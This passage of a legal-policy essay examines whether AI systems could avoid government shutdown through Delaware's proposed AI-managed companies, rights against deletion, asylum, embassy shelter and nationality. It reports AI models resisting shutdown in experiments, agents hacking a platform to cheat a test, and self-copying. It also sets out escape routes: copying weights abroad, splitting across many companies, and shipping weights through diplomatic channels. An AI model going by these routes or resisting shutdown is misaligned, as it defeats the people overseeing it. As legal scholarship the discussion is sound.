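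The bill may never reach that stage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in mid-November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, has criticised the liability protection as too generous.

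*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), the article announcing the plan, partly answers Comer's question about the industry. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits those businesses.

### What the company form would protect

The draft gives an AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other Delaware law. The phrase applies to the company, not to the agent that manages it, though it might attract an AI system that wanted to keep running.

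Every applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent when the test ends, or earlier if the state suspends or revokes its participation. The application must also describe emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity by the agent. The member may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and must amend the operating agreement only if the change would make its summary of the agent inaccurate. A member could therefore keep the company but retrain the agent that manages it until little of the agent's original behaviour remained.

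If an AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. A court may dissolve the company if it goes 30 days without one. Any suitable agent will do, so the member could delete one model and install a competitor's, and the AIC would keep the same name, contracts and bank account.

The agent could not go to court to stop the member from destroying it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. Destroying a valuable agent might breach the member's duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, but the person entitled to sue for the company would usually be the member who had destroyed the agent.

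The draft lets the member dissolve the AIC at will. A sympathetic member could perhaps give up that power in the operating agreement, because the draft does not list this rule among those the agreement cannot change. But only the AIC and the member may enforce the agreement, and the member controls the AIC's lawsuits, so the promise would offer little protection if the member changed its mind.

Bayern's method would not work either. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the draft forbids the operating agreement to say otherwise. One AIC may not be the member of another, which rules out a pair of AICs that own each other. A member that goes bankrupt automatically stops being a member, so bankruptcy can also leave an AIC without one. In this respect, an AI agent might be less secure inside an AIC than as ordinary software, which a bankrupt owner's creditors could simply sell.

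Dissolving an AIC would not delete the agent. The company would pay its debts and give the member what remained, and it could keep operating for a reasonable time if that raised the value of its assets. If it owned the agent's weights, it could sell them, possibly to a buyer abroad. The draft does not define "terminate" or require deletion, so an applicant could probably comply by suspending the agent and keeping the weights. Participants must keep their business records for two years, including everything the agent received or produced. That could preserve much of an agent's stored state, but the duty does not clearly cover the weights.

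The form offers some protection against the member's creditors. If the AIC owned the weights, a creditor of the member could not seize them directly. The creditor could claim the profits due to the member or, if those fell short, ask a court to sell the whole company to another eligible owner, and the agent could keep running under that owner. The form therefore protects the member's other wealth, the company's contracts and, to a degree, the company's property, but it does not protect the agent from its owner or from the state of Delaware.

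Another country could copy the form but leave out the safeguards, for example by forbidding the owner to remove or retrain the agent. In that hypothetical case, an American owner might ask an American court to confirm that it could dismiss the agent. Under the internal affairs rule, the court would normally apply the law of the country where the owner had incorporated the company, so the owner might lose. A regulator's shutdown order concerns what the company does to the public, so the regulator's own law would govern it. A foreign company form could therefore protect an AI system from its owner much better than from a government.

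### Many companies using one model

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, argues that giving AI systems legal personality of any kind can leave the people they harm without adequate compensation (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide one business among many entities and give each very little money. A victim can then claim only against the entity that caused the harm, and requiring a minimum amount of capital for each entity does little to protect the victim.

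Many of the entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause all of them to do harm at once. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but under current rules it pays only a small part of the damage. Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank sells on the risk of its loans. Securitisation rules require the seller to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, but Zucca argues that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all of the losses that the entities' owners could not pay. He proposes treating entities under common control as one for liability purposes and requiring developers to hold capital against defects in their models.

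Delaware's draft would limit such splitting for now, because each innovation needs its own application and the committee can refuse it. But the draft does not restrict a member to one AIC, and the annual tax is only $1,000. If Delaware later made the form generally available, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the trial goes well, the committee's scrutiny might disappear and Zucca's objection would apply in full.

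The same splitting could frustrate a shutdown order. If a thousand companies in twenty countries each ran a copy of one model, an order against one company would leave the other 999 running, unless the order also covered companies acting in concert with that one. Pursuing the developer might work better, but only if the companies depended on the developer's servers. If each held its own copy of the weights, the authority would have to deal with them one by one.

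Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue the opposite, that legal form makes an AI agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable" and gives its victims someone to sue. They also expect the activity to move offshore if the United States offers it no legal form. The draft gives the first argument some support. An AIC must have a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware and a human contact, and these names and addresses would greatly help an authority trying to stop an AI system. The AIC's manager must also document every action in a signed record. The law would presume that the company knew whatever the AI agent knew, and that the AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

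Quinn notes that the draft exempts many of the records participants give the state from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public would see less than the regulators. Zucca's objection also still applies even if harm can be traced, because a victim may know exactly which company caused the harm and still find that it has no money. Registration is voluntary, and an owner who wanted to keep an AI system running against a government's wishes would be unlikely to choose a legal form that requires the ability to terminate it. Such an owner could use an ordinary company somewhere else.

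## Whether a right not to be deleted would prevent a shutdown

No country has recognised an AI system as a natural person with rights for its own sake. If one did, a court there could order the owner not to delete the weights and the data centre not to wipe its disks while the case went on, which it could not do on a company's behalf. It could also make the government explain to a judge why it wanted the system stopped. It is much less clear that the court could order anyone to keep the system running, since somebody would have to pay for the electricity.

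Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, told The Guardian in December 2025 that AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, a blog post that quotes the interview, replies that governments jail people all the time even though people have rights. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon's *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026) develops that reply in full, mainly under US law.

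### Why suspension is easier to justify than deletion

Alexander and Simon argue that a new difficulty arises only if an AI system is treated as a natural person, because a government can already dissolve a company. They would reserve natural personhood for systems that can reason, govern themselves, keep one identity over time and probably feel. Such systems should also be inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. Alexander and Simon think no current system qualifies.

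A system that nobody could align with human values would probably not qualify for the right, so the right would not prevent anyone from switching it off. This applies to many of the systems that worry Bengio most. But it holds only if the country granting the right uses the same criteria, and a country that wanted to shelter a dangerous system could leave out the moral ones.

Alexander and Simon assume, as a working hypothesis, that a qualifying system would have a right to "continuity of existence", the counterpart of a human's right to life. It would protect the system from permanent deletion and entitle it to keep its stored state and a single, unified identity. They weigh this right against the human right to life, which appears in a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, and against governments' duty to protect people from being killed.

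The argument then depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. Suspension keeps the weights and stored state, so in their view it preserves the system's continuity of existence. It restricts only the system's liberty, and courts let governments restrict people's liberty for quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment. Suspension might even be milder, because a prisoner experiences the sentence and ages, whereas a suspended system would experience nothing and lose none of its future. Courts that balance rights usually ask whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, so deletion is hard to justify if suspension would protect the public.

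Due process requires a government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property, so it determines how the suspension should happen. The main American test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A court weighs three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. All three favour suspending a system that might cause a catastrophe, because the danger is great and the government can restart the system if the suspension was a mistake.

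Alexander and Simon sketch a hypothetical procedure in which a separate AI system without rights would monitor the others and immediately suspend any that met published risk criteria. They suggest using Scientist AI, a design Bengio himself has proposed for a system with high intelligence but few goals and few ways to act on the world. A board of humans and AI persons would then hear the case. An agent chosen in advance would speak for the suspended system, and the board's decision could be appealed. Regular reviews would follow, and at each one the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. They accept that a permanent suspension would amount to deletion.

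A system that had already done serious harm would go to trial instead. A court might then order deletion, but only under the standards that apply to the death penalty.

This answers Bengio well on legal permission, since the government could stop the system first and argue about it afterwards. The weak point is the claim that a suspended system poses no risk to others, though Alexander and Simon allow that some risk would remain with each one. Someone could steal the stored weights, or a later government could restart the system. If a model could help people build biological weapons, a regulator might reasonably conclude that only deletion was safe. Alexander and Simon name no finding that would make them give up their view, but it would fail if such cases turned out to be common.

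They are also unclear about how strong the right is. They call it something like a non-derogable right, which a government cannot set aside, but they also write that a court may infringe it if it follows the proper procedure. Only the second reading would let a court approve deletion just because the stored weights were dangerous, and the right would then protect the system much less.

Anthropic already treats ending a service and deleting a model as separate decisions. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon cite this, along with Anthropic's concern for the models' possible welfare, as evidence that storing retired models need not bankrupt a developer. Anthropic still withdraws models from service. When it retired Claude 3 Sonnet earlier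 that year, more than a hundred people attended a funeral for the model, according to Mark Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026). The commitment gives the models no right to enforce it, and a company's promise would be a poor defence against a deletion order like the one Everalbum accepted.

### The same argument in a foreign court

Alexander and Simon focus on US law because many leading AI companies are American. An owner trying to protect a system from an American order would look for a court outside the US.

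Much of their reasoning would also apply in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights also balances rights, and it allows detention for public safety under certain conditions. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), it required objective medical evidence of a serious mental disorder and allowed detention to continue only while the disorder persisted. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), it ruled in favour of a man with HIV whom the authorities had confined to hospital for about a year and a half in total, because they had not shown that confinement was a last resort. A European court might therefore allow an AI person to be suspended, but first ask why cutting off its internet access would not have been enough. Canadian courts ask a similar question under the *Oakes* test, which requires a government to justify any limit on a Charter right and to impair the right as little as it reasonably can.

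Deletion would be harder to justify in Canada and much of Europe than in the United States. Canada has abolished the death penalty, and a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights forbids it in all circumstances for the states that have joined the protocol. If deleting an AI person counted as an execution, courts in these countries could not order it even after a fair trial, but an American court might be able to.

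Alexander and Simon show that a host state could recognise an AI system's rights and still suspend it, but not that the state would have to do so because another government asked.

A government's duty to protect life mainly covers people within its jurisdiction. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate threat to an identified person's life. If a system running in the host state were attacking hospitals in the ordering state, the host would have good moral and diplomatic reasons to stop it, but the host's human rights law might not require it to.

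The host's judges would also want evidence. If the ordering state relied on classified intelligence that it would not share, a court that took due process seriously might refuse to keep the system suspended. The safeguards that would make a suspension fair in a domestic case could therefore give a foreign court a defensible reason to reject it.

A host state could also grant a much broader right. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems should have a right to protection from any external interference they have not consented to, whether by humans or other AI systems. Suspension would violate that right as clearly as deletion would. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a narrower option he calls "patchy rights". For example, a system that might or might not be a person could have full protection against murder, but authorities following an official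 process could pause or modify it much more readily than they could an adult human. A country that adopted this version could still cooperate with most foreign suspension orders.

### A chimpanzee in Argentina and an elephant in New York

Courts have disagreed about rights for non-human beings. In Argentina, an animal-rights group sought habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful detention, for Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in the Mendoza zoo. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted the request, declared Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Cecilia arrived there in April 2017.

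The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group now challenging Utah's ban on AI personhood, sought the same remedy, habeas corpus, in New York for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The state's highest court refused 5–2 in June 2022. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and worried about how a different ruling would affect farming, pet ownership and medical research. The dissenting judges replied that courts had used the writ before to help people whom the law denied full rights, including enslaved people.

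The Argentine ruling that Cecilia, a chimpanzee, had rights would help an AI system less than it seems to, though the system's lawyer would still prefer it. A single provincial judge issued it, and no other country was demanding that Argentina destroy Cecilia. Brazil only had to admit her, not agree that she had rights.

Habeas corpus is also a remedy for detention. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is suspension, which Alexander and Simon expect courts to allow. A lawyer trying to prevent deletion would probably need a different kind of claim. When Cecilia won, she was moved from one keeper to another, not freed. A judge who followed her case might order a trusted institution to store the AI system's weights without requiring anyone to run them.

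### The case against granting any rights

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) opposes granting such rights. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They argue that an AI system could deserve a natural person's rights only if it had a unified conscious life that lasted over time and could go well or badly for it. They think the design of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They also argue that even if today's systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that this problem gets worse as AI systems work more like swarms.

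Their other argument is practical. Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) states that "AI rights inherently mean loss of control". In his view, rights exist to provide freedom from control, and some AI systems would use any right they received to press for more. Companies have gained many of the rights of people over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI system could argue its own case far more persuasively than a company can. Brakel, who also works at the Future of Life Institute, expects AI systems with rights to sue over even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content, and sometimes win.

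Alexander and Simon can fairly reply that no right is unlimited. That answers the claim that rights legally rule out control, but not the worry about what would happen after twenty years of lawsuits by tireless litigants. The history of companies supports both sides. Companies accumulated rights, as Hoel says, but governments can still fine them and close them down. However, companies have always been run by humans, which may not be true of AI systems.

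Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness, so an AI system with a single, lasting, feeling self would undermine their first argument. They would rather nobody built one, and recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Their second argument would look much weaker if a country gave AI systems limited rights for many years and could still shut them down when it needed to. The same experience would answer Bengio's argument. No country has tried this, and Hoel and Aguirre would say it is too dangerous to try.

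### Rights as a reason not to fight

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein support some rights for AI systems for the sake of human safety. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have different goals. They argue that the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm could give such a system a reason not to fight humans, though a right not to be deleted probably would not on its own.

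They use a simple game to show why. For humans, "attacking" includes shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The numbers measure how well each side does by its own standards.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

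If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

If the law forbids humans to delete an AI system needlessly, its owner can still make it work almost entirely on the owner's goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when humans exploit the system and it obeys, this right moves a payoff of 1,500 from humans to the system, leaving it with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The system now does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000. Humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000, so the two sides keep the peace on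 unequal terms.

That peace depends heavily on the payoffs. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so their combined payoff must exceed 4,000. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can meet both conditions, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The AI system would also have to believe that the right would last. Honouring it would burden humans, so they would be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected AI systems to grow more powerful. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters cited by Brakel, 77 percent said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 percent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights. A system that knew this might expect repeal and decide to attack first.

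Salib and Goldstein think contracts avoid both problems because trade makes both sides better off. For example, humans might provide computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. With enough such trades, each side would expect to gain more from continuing to trade than from destroying the other.

The main reply is that humans could break this promise too. If AI systems became very rich, a legislature could confiscate their wealth. Salib and Goldstein's model implies that humans would lose more in future trade than they gained from the seizure, but that holds only while each side has something the other wants. They argue that human labour could keep some value even after AI systems became better at every task, because the systems' own time would be too valuable to spend on everything. It is less obvious that a system would keep paying for resources it could seize by force. Their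 theory concerns behaviour and does not depend on consciousness, so it would be refuted if capable AI systems with profitable contracts attacked people anyway.

Alexander and Simon are more hopeful about a right to continued existence. They argue that a system would have less reason to resist being switched off if it trusted a legal guarantee that someone would preserve it and review its case. Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, which fits this argument, though the models may only have been playing a role. But the guarantee works only if the system believes it, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that it would.

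If a second country granted the right, the promise not to delete the system could be more believable, because the first country's legislature could not repeal it. The system would then depend on the host state to honor the right, and it would still need chips to run. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company forbidden to delete a model could give nearly all its computers to a successor, leaving the old model with almost none. For a system trying to keep running abroad, the right to own money and pay its own bills might be more useful than the right not to be deleted.

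### Which copy has the right?

Suppose an owner copies an AI system to the host state, and the ordering state then deletes the original. Whether the deletion violates a right not to be deleted depends on what the rights-holder is.

If a right not to be deleted protects the weights, deleting a copy does not violate it as long as an identical file exists abroad. The right would protect only the last copy. After a system escaped abroad, the state that ordered the shutdown could therefore recognise the right in full and still lawfully delete every copy within its reach.

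If the rights-holder is a running copy with its own memory, Friday's deletion destroyed four days of experience that the foreign copy does not have. Preserving the weights, as Anthropic does, would not be enough on this view, because the copy's memory would still be lost. But running copies of today's models end whenever a task or conversation is over, and a court could hardly treat each one as a death.

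The rights-holder might instead be a particular machine, such as a robot whose memory is built in and cannot be backed up. Alexander and Simon suggest that a lasting identity may be easier to establish in such a case. No foreign copy could exist, so the robot would have to cross the border physically to escape.

Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models have the kind of identity that personhood requires, since one model has billions of short-lived, overlapping running copies. The Hugging Face incident shows how difficult it would be to count persons. The agents on the message board ran on two models, so a court would find two candidates for personhood if it counted sets of weights and about 1,200 if it counted running copies. Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others, which would matter legally as a fatal sacrifice only if the court counted running copies.

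According to Alexander and Simon, Schwitzgebel rejects the argument that having a backup makes deletion less serious in general because the system's existence is less fragile than a human life. Alexander and Simon's own version of the right includes a single, unified identity, which raises a further problem. If a system copied itself abroad, both the original and the copy could claim that identity, and the host country's court would have to decide which of them could sue. Their case for suspension avoids this problem because pausing a system and restarting it on the same machine doesn't create a second copy.

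Copies also complicate a shutdown when nobody claims any rights for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the risk that an AI agent will copy itself onto other computers and household devices, and that the copies will keep acting after the original has stopped. No identifiable legal person would be responsible for an unregistered copy, and there would be no central point from which to shut them all down. The state ordering the shutdown would therefore still have to find the copies, even if it won every argument about rights.

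## Asylum and nationality applied to an AI system

A person fleeing a government's orders can ask another country for asylum or try to become its citizen. No AI system is known to have applied for asylum. In the one well-known case of a country offering citizenship to a machine, Saudi Arabia offered it to a robot in 2017 without receiving an application.

States that have joined the 1951 Refugee Convention must protect anyone who meets its definition of a refugee, and they may choose to shelter people who don't. An AI system would almost certainly not meet the definition, but a friendly government could shelter it anyway.

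### The refugee definition

By 2010, 147 states had joined the 1951 Refugee Convention, its 1967 Protocol or both, according to the UN refugee agency's edition of the two treaties, *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*. Article 1A(2) of the Convention defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The person must also be unable to get that country's protection, or unwilling to seek it because of the fear. A claim fails if any of these elements is missing.

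| Element | AI system today | AI system that one country treats as a natural person |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fails | Could pass in that country, probably fails elsewhere |
| Outside its own country | Unclear | Unclear |
| Well-founded fear | Depends on whether fear has to be an emotion | The same |
| Persecution | Fails | Possible for deletion, unlikely for a fair suspension |
| One of the five grounds | Fails in most cases | Fails in most cases |
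| No protection at home | Probably passes | Depends on the ordering state's courts |

The Convention does not define "person", but courts read a treaty's words in context, and the context here suggests a human being. The preamble cites the principle that "human beings shall enjoy fundamental rights and freedoms without discrimination", and the model travel document annexed to the Convention has spaces for the refugee's height, hair and eye colour. Companies were already legal persons in 1951, but they are not generally thought capable of being refugees, so having a company's legal status would not help an AI system qualify as one.

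A country that made AI systems natural persons could read "person" more broadly in its own asylum decisions, but the other parties to the Refugee Convention would not have to follow. A lawyer for an AI system could point out that courts have widened the refugee definition before. Many now accept gay people and women fleeing domestic violence as members of a particular social group, which the drafters probably did not have in mind, but those applicants were all human. *Do Androids Dream of Asylum?* (Kathrani, 2018), a film review, considers how the artificial humans in the *Blade Runner* films would fare under refugee law. It concludes that applicants whom officials saw as objects would do no better than human asylum seekers, who often struggle, but it does not work through the definition.

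An AI system has no nationality. The refugee definition also covers stateless people outside the country where they used to live, but that country is hard to identify for an AI system. Suppose its weights were on servers in Virginia and someone sent a copy to the host state. If the rights-holder is the set of weights, it is still in Virginia as well as in the host state. If it is a running copy that started in the host state, it was never in Virginia and has not fled any country.

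Asylum authorities commonly look for both a real fear and an objective reason for it. The shutdown tests give little reason to think that current models feel fear. Some refugee lawyers, notably James Hathaway, argue that "fear" in the Convention means only the expectation of harm. On that reading, a signed deletion order would be strong evidence. The US Supreme Court suggested in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough.

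The Refugee Convention does not define persecution. Courts generally look for a serious violation of basic rights and distinguish it from ordinary law enforcement, so facing prison for robbing a bank does not make someone a refugee. Deleting an AI system today violates no right that the system holds. If it had the right to continued existence that Alexander and Simon propose, deletion without a hearing might count as persecution, though suspension with regular reviews probably would not.

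Most claims would fail to meet any of the five grounds for asylum, even if an AI system had every right a human has. A regulator that orders a model deleted because the model helps people make nerve gas is reacting to what the model can do, not to its race, religion or politics. A claim would fit the grounds best if a government wanted to destroy a chatbot because of what it told users about a rigged election. The chatbot would not need to have political opinions, because authorities can accept a claim when the persecutors merely attribute an opinion to the claimant.

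A law requiring the deletion of every AI system above a certain size might raise the "particular social group" ground, since many courts define such a group by a characteristic its members cannot change. The government would reply that it was acting against a danger, and I expect most courts would agree.

When the government itself has ordered the deletion, an applicant seldom has to prove much more to show that it lacks protection at home. That could change if that government's courts were willing to hear the system's case. A person with several nationalities must also have a good reason for refusing the protection of each country, so an AI system that had collected citizenships from friendly governments would have a weaker claim.

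### Exclusion and the rule against return

Article 1F(b) excludes anyone for whom there are "serious reasons for considering" that they committed a serious non-political crime before the country of refuge admitted them. It requires no conviction. Criminal law does not currently treat AI systems as capable of committing crimes, but that might change in a country that made them natural persons. The exclusion would then cover many of the systems that governments most want to delete. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which would hardly count as a political crime if a human did it.

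The main benefit of refugee status is protection from return under Article 33, known as *non-refoulement*. A state may not send a refugee to any territory where their life or freedom would be threatened because of one of the five grounds. States cannot opt out of this rule when they join the Convention, and UNHCR notes that the parties have recognised its core as part of customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

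The rule in Article 33 has two exceptions. A refugee cannot rely on it if there are reasonable grounds to consider them a danger to the host country's security, or if they have a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and are a danger to the host country's community. Both exceptions concern danger to the host, so a system that threatened only the state that ordered its shutdown might not fall under either. Humans who lose the protection of Article 33 can still rely on the ban on returning anyone to torture, which has no exceptions, but no comparable rule protects software.

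A more basic problem for an AI system is that Article 33 prohibits return, and the state that ordered the shutdown does not need the system back. The host could simply wipe the disks where they are. Criminal law and human rights law already forbid the host to kill a human refugee, but an AI system would need a separate law against deletion. Sending back one copy, on the other hand, would do the system little harm if the host kept another.

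### Asylum as a government's choice

A government that wants to shelter an AI system can ignore all of these difficulties. Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reproduced by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, gives everyone the right to "seek and enjoy" asylum from persecution but does not oblige any state to grant it. The International Court of Justice (1950) held that when a fugitive is already on the host's territory, granting asylum "in no way derogates from the sovereignty" of the state where the offence took place.

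For a human, asylum mainly means permission to stay in a country. Software doesn't need that permission, so a government granting asylum to an AI system would be promising not to carry out foreign orders against it, and might also forbid anyone to delete its weights. The government could withdraw that promise as easily as it made it.

Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, has depended on a promise of this kind since 2013, when he gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance. The United States revoked his passport, according to The Independent's *Putin grants NSA leaker Edward Snowden Russian citizenship*, and he spent more than five weeks in the transit area of a Moscow airport. The US attorney general assured Russia in writing that Snowden would face neither torture nor the death penalty. Russia still gave him temporary asylum, which Russian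 law distinguishes from refugee status. The decision caused a major confrontation with the Obama administration, according to BQ Prime's *Putin Gives Russian Citizenship to US Fugitive Edward Snowden*.

Snowden's position has become more secure since then. Axios' *Putin grants Russian citizenship to whistleblower Edward Snowden* (2022) reports that he received permanent residency in October 2020 and citizenship in September 2022. The US State Department still wanted him to stand trial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Rather curious timing’* (2022). In October 2026 he was still living in Moscow, and his lawyer said his wife and children were applying for citizenship through the ordinary procedure, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

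Russia had no extradition treaty with the United States, and relations grew much worse after 2014, so it had little reason to give Snowden up. An AI system would cost its host more than Snowden has cost Russia, because it would need chips and electricity, but it could also be far more useful. The American assurance that Snowden would not face the death penalty suggests that a state ordering a shutdown might promise to suspend the system instead of deleting it. That would answer the host's best human rights objection, but it would make no difference to a host that wanted the system for itself.

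Snowden said that he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and had taken none to Russia. In July 2013, under pressure from the British government, *The Guardian* destroyed the computers that held its London copy while technicians from British intelligence watched, but it continued reporting from copies abroad. Russia's protection of Snowden played no part in preserving the documents. An AI system's weights could also survive through copies in other countries, without a grant of asylum.

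### Shelter in an embassy

A government can also shelter a fugitive in its embassy inside the ordering state, but its legal position there is much weaker. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950). Peruvian authorities sought Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the head of a political party, for leading a failed military rebellion in October 1948. Three months later he took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave the country safely.

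The court ruled that Colombia could not bind Peru by deciding on its own that Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre's offence was political, and that Peru did not have to let him leave. It accepted that military rebellion was not an ordinary crime, but found by ten votes to six that the asylum did not meet the terms of the regional treaty, because he faced regular legal proceedings and no urgent danger. In a second judgment, the International Court of Justice (1951) held that the asylum had to end but that Colombia did not have to hand him over. It left the two governments to work out how to end it, and he remained in the embassy until 1954.

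Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London. He entered in June 2012 to avoid extradition to Sweden, where prosecutors wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences, and said he feared that Sweden would send him on to the United States. Ecuador granted him asylum, but Britain does not recognise asylum in embassies and refused to let him travel to Ecuador. Ecuador made him a citizen in December 2017 and asked Britain to accept him as a diplomat, but Britain refused.

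By then Ecuador had a new president, Lenín Moreno, who found Assange a nuisance. In April 2019 his government withdrew the asylum, suspended Assange's citizenship and invited the British police into the embassy. The change of government had ended Assange's protection without the police having to force their way in. He spent five years in a British prison fighting extradition to the United States, then pleaded guilty to one American charge in June 2024 and went home to Australia.

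An AI system in an embassy would have some of the same problems. Police could not enter to seize the server without the ambassador's consent, but the building's electricity and internet connection would come from the surrounding city, and few embassies could house enough chips to run a large model at scale. Unlike Assange, however, the weights would not need safe passage to an airport. The embassy would be more useful for getting them out of the country than for housing the system, because it could send them home over an encrypted connection or in a diplomatic bag, which the local authorities may not open.

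### Sophia's citizenship

In October 2017, the organisers of an investment conference in Riyadh announced that Saudi Arabia had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Critics noted that Sophia had appeared on stage without the headscarf and male guardian then expected of Saudi women. Kathrani mentions both this announcement and a similar gesture in Tokyo, where a piece of AI software received residency.

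The announcement had no known legal effect. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have published a decree setting out Sophia's rights, and Hanson Robotics continued to own and exhibit the robot. Nobody seems to have argued that the company needed Saudi permission to switch it off or take it apart. The citizenship is best understood as publicity for the conference, though it shows that a government may be willing to call a machine a citizen when doing so creates no obligations.

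A government that seriously wanted to give an AI system nationality would have to change its law, because nationality laws are written around birth, parents, marriage and residence. International law would leave it largely free to do so. In *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, Peter Spiro (2019) finds that the only clear limit in the customary law of the early twentieth century was that a state could not naturalise people against their will. That limit would be hard to apply to an AI system, because its developer could train it to accept or refuse nationality.

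### When other countries must respect a nationality

Outside the host state, a new nationality could help an AI system if other countries had to recognize it. The best-known judgment on this point is the International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)* (1955). Friedrich Nottebohm, a German, had lived and done business in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939, a month after the Second World War began, he applied for citizenship of neutral Liechtenstein, where one of his brothers lived. Liechtenstein waived its three-year residence requirement in return for fees and an annual tax, and he took the oath eleven days after applying.

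Guatemala later entered the war against Germany, and in 1943 it detained Nottebohm as an enemy alien and took his property. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. The court held, by eleven votes to three, that Liechtenstein could not bring the claim. Liechtenstein was free to decide who its citizens were, but Guatemala did not have to respect its right to protect Nottebohm unless his citizenship reflected a real connection to Liechtenstein. The court considered factors such as his home, business interests, family ties and participation in public life, and nearly all of these connected him to Guatemala or Germany.

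An AI system that became a citizen of the host state a week after a deletion order would be in much the same position as Nottebohm. Its developer, its users and the data centre that trained it might all be in the ordering state, and it would have no family or public life in the host state to weigh against those ties. If the ordering state deleted the copies on its own territory and the host protested, the ordering state could therefore cite the judgment in reply. But the host could protect a copy on its own territory even if no other state recognised the citizenship.

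Spiro argues that the "genuine link" test was never a general rule of international law, and that later tribunals used it mainly in disputes about people with two nationalities. The Investment Migration Council, an association for the business of selling residence and citizenship, published his paper and has an interest in that conclusion, but he also cites a growing number of other scholars who reject the test. Even if he is right, the rule he defends concerns states' freedom to naturalise humans, and a court could refuse to extend it to software.

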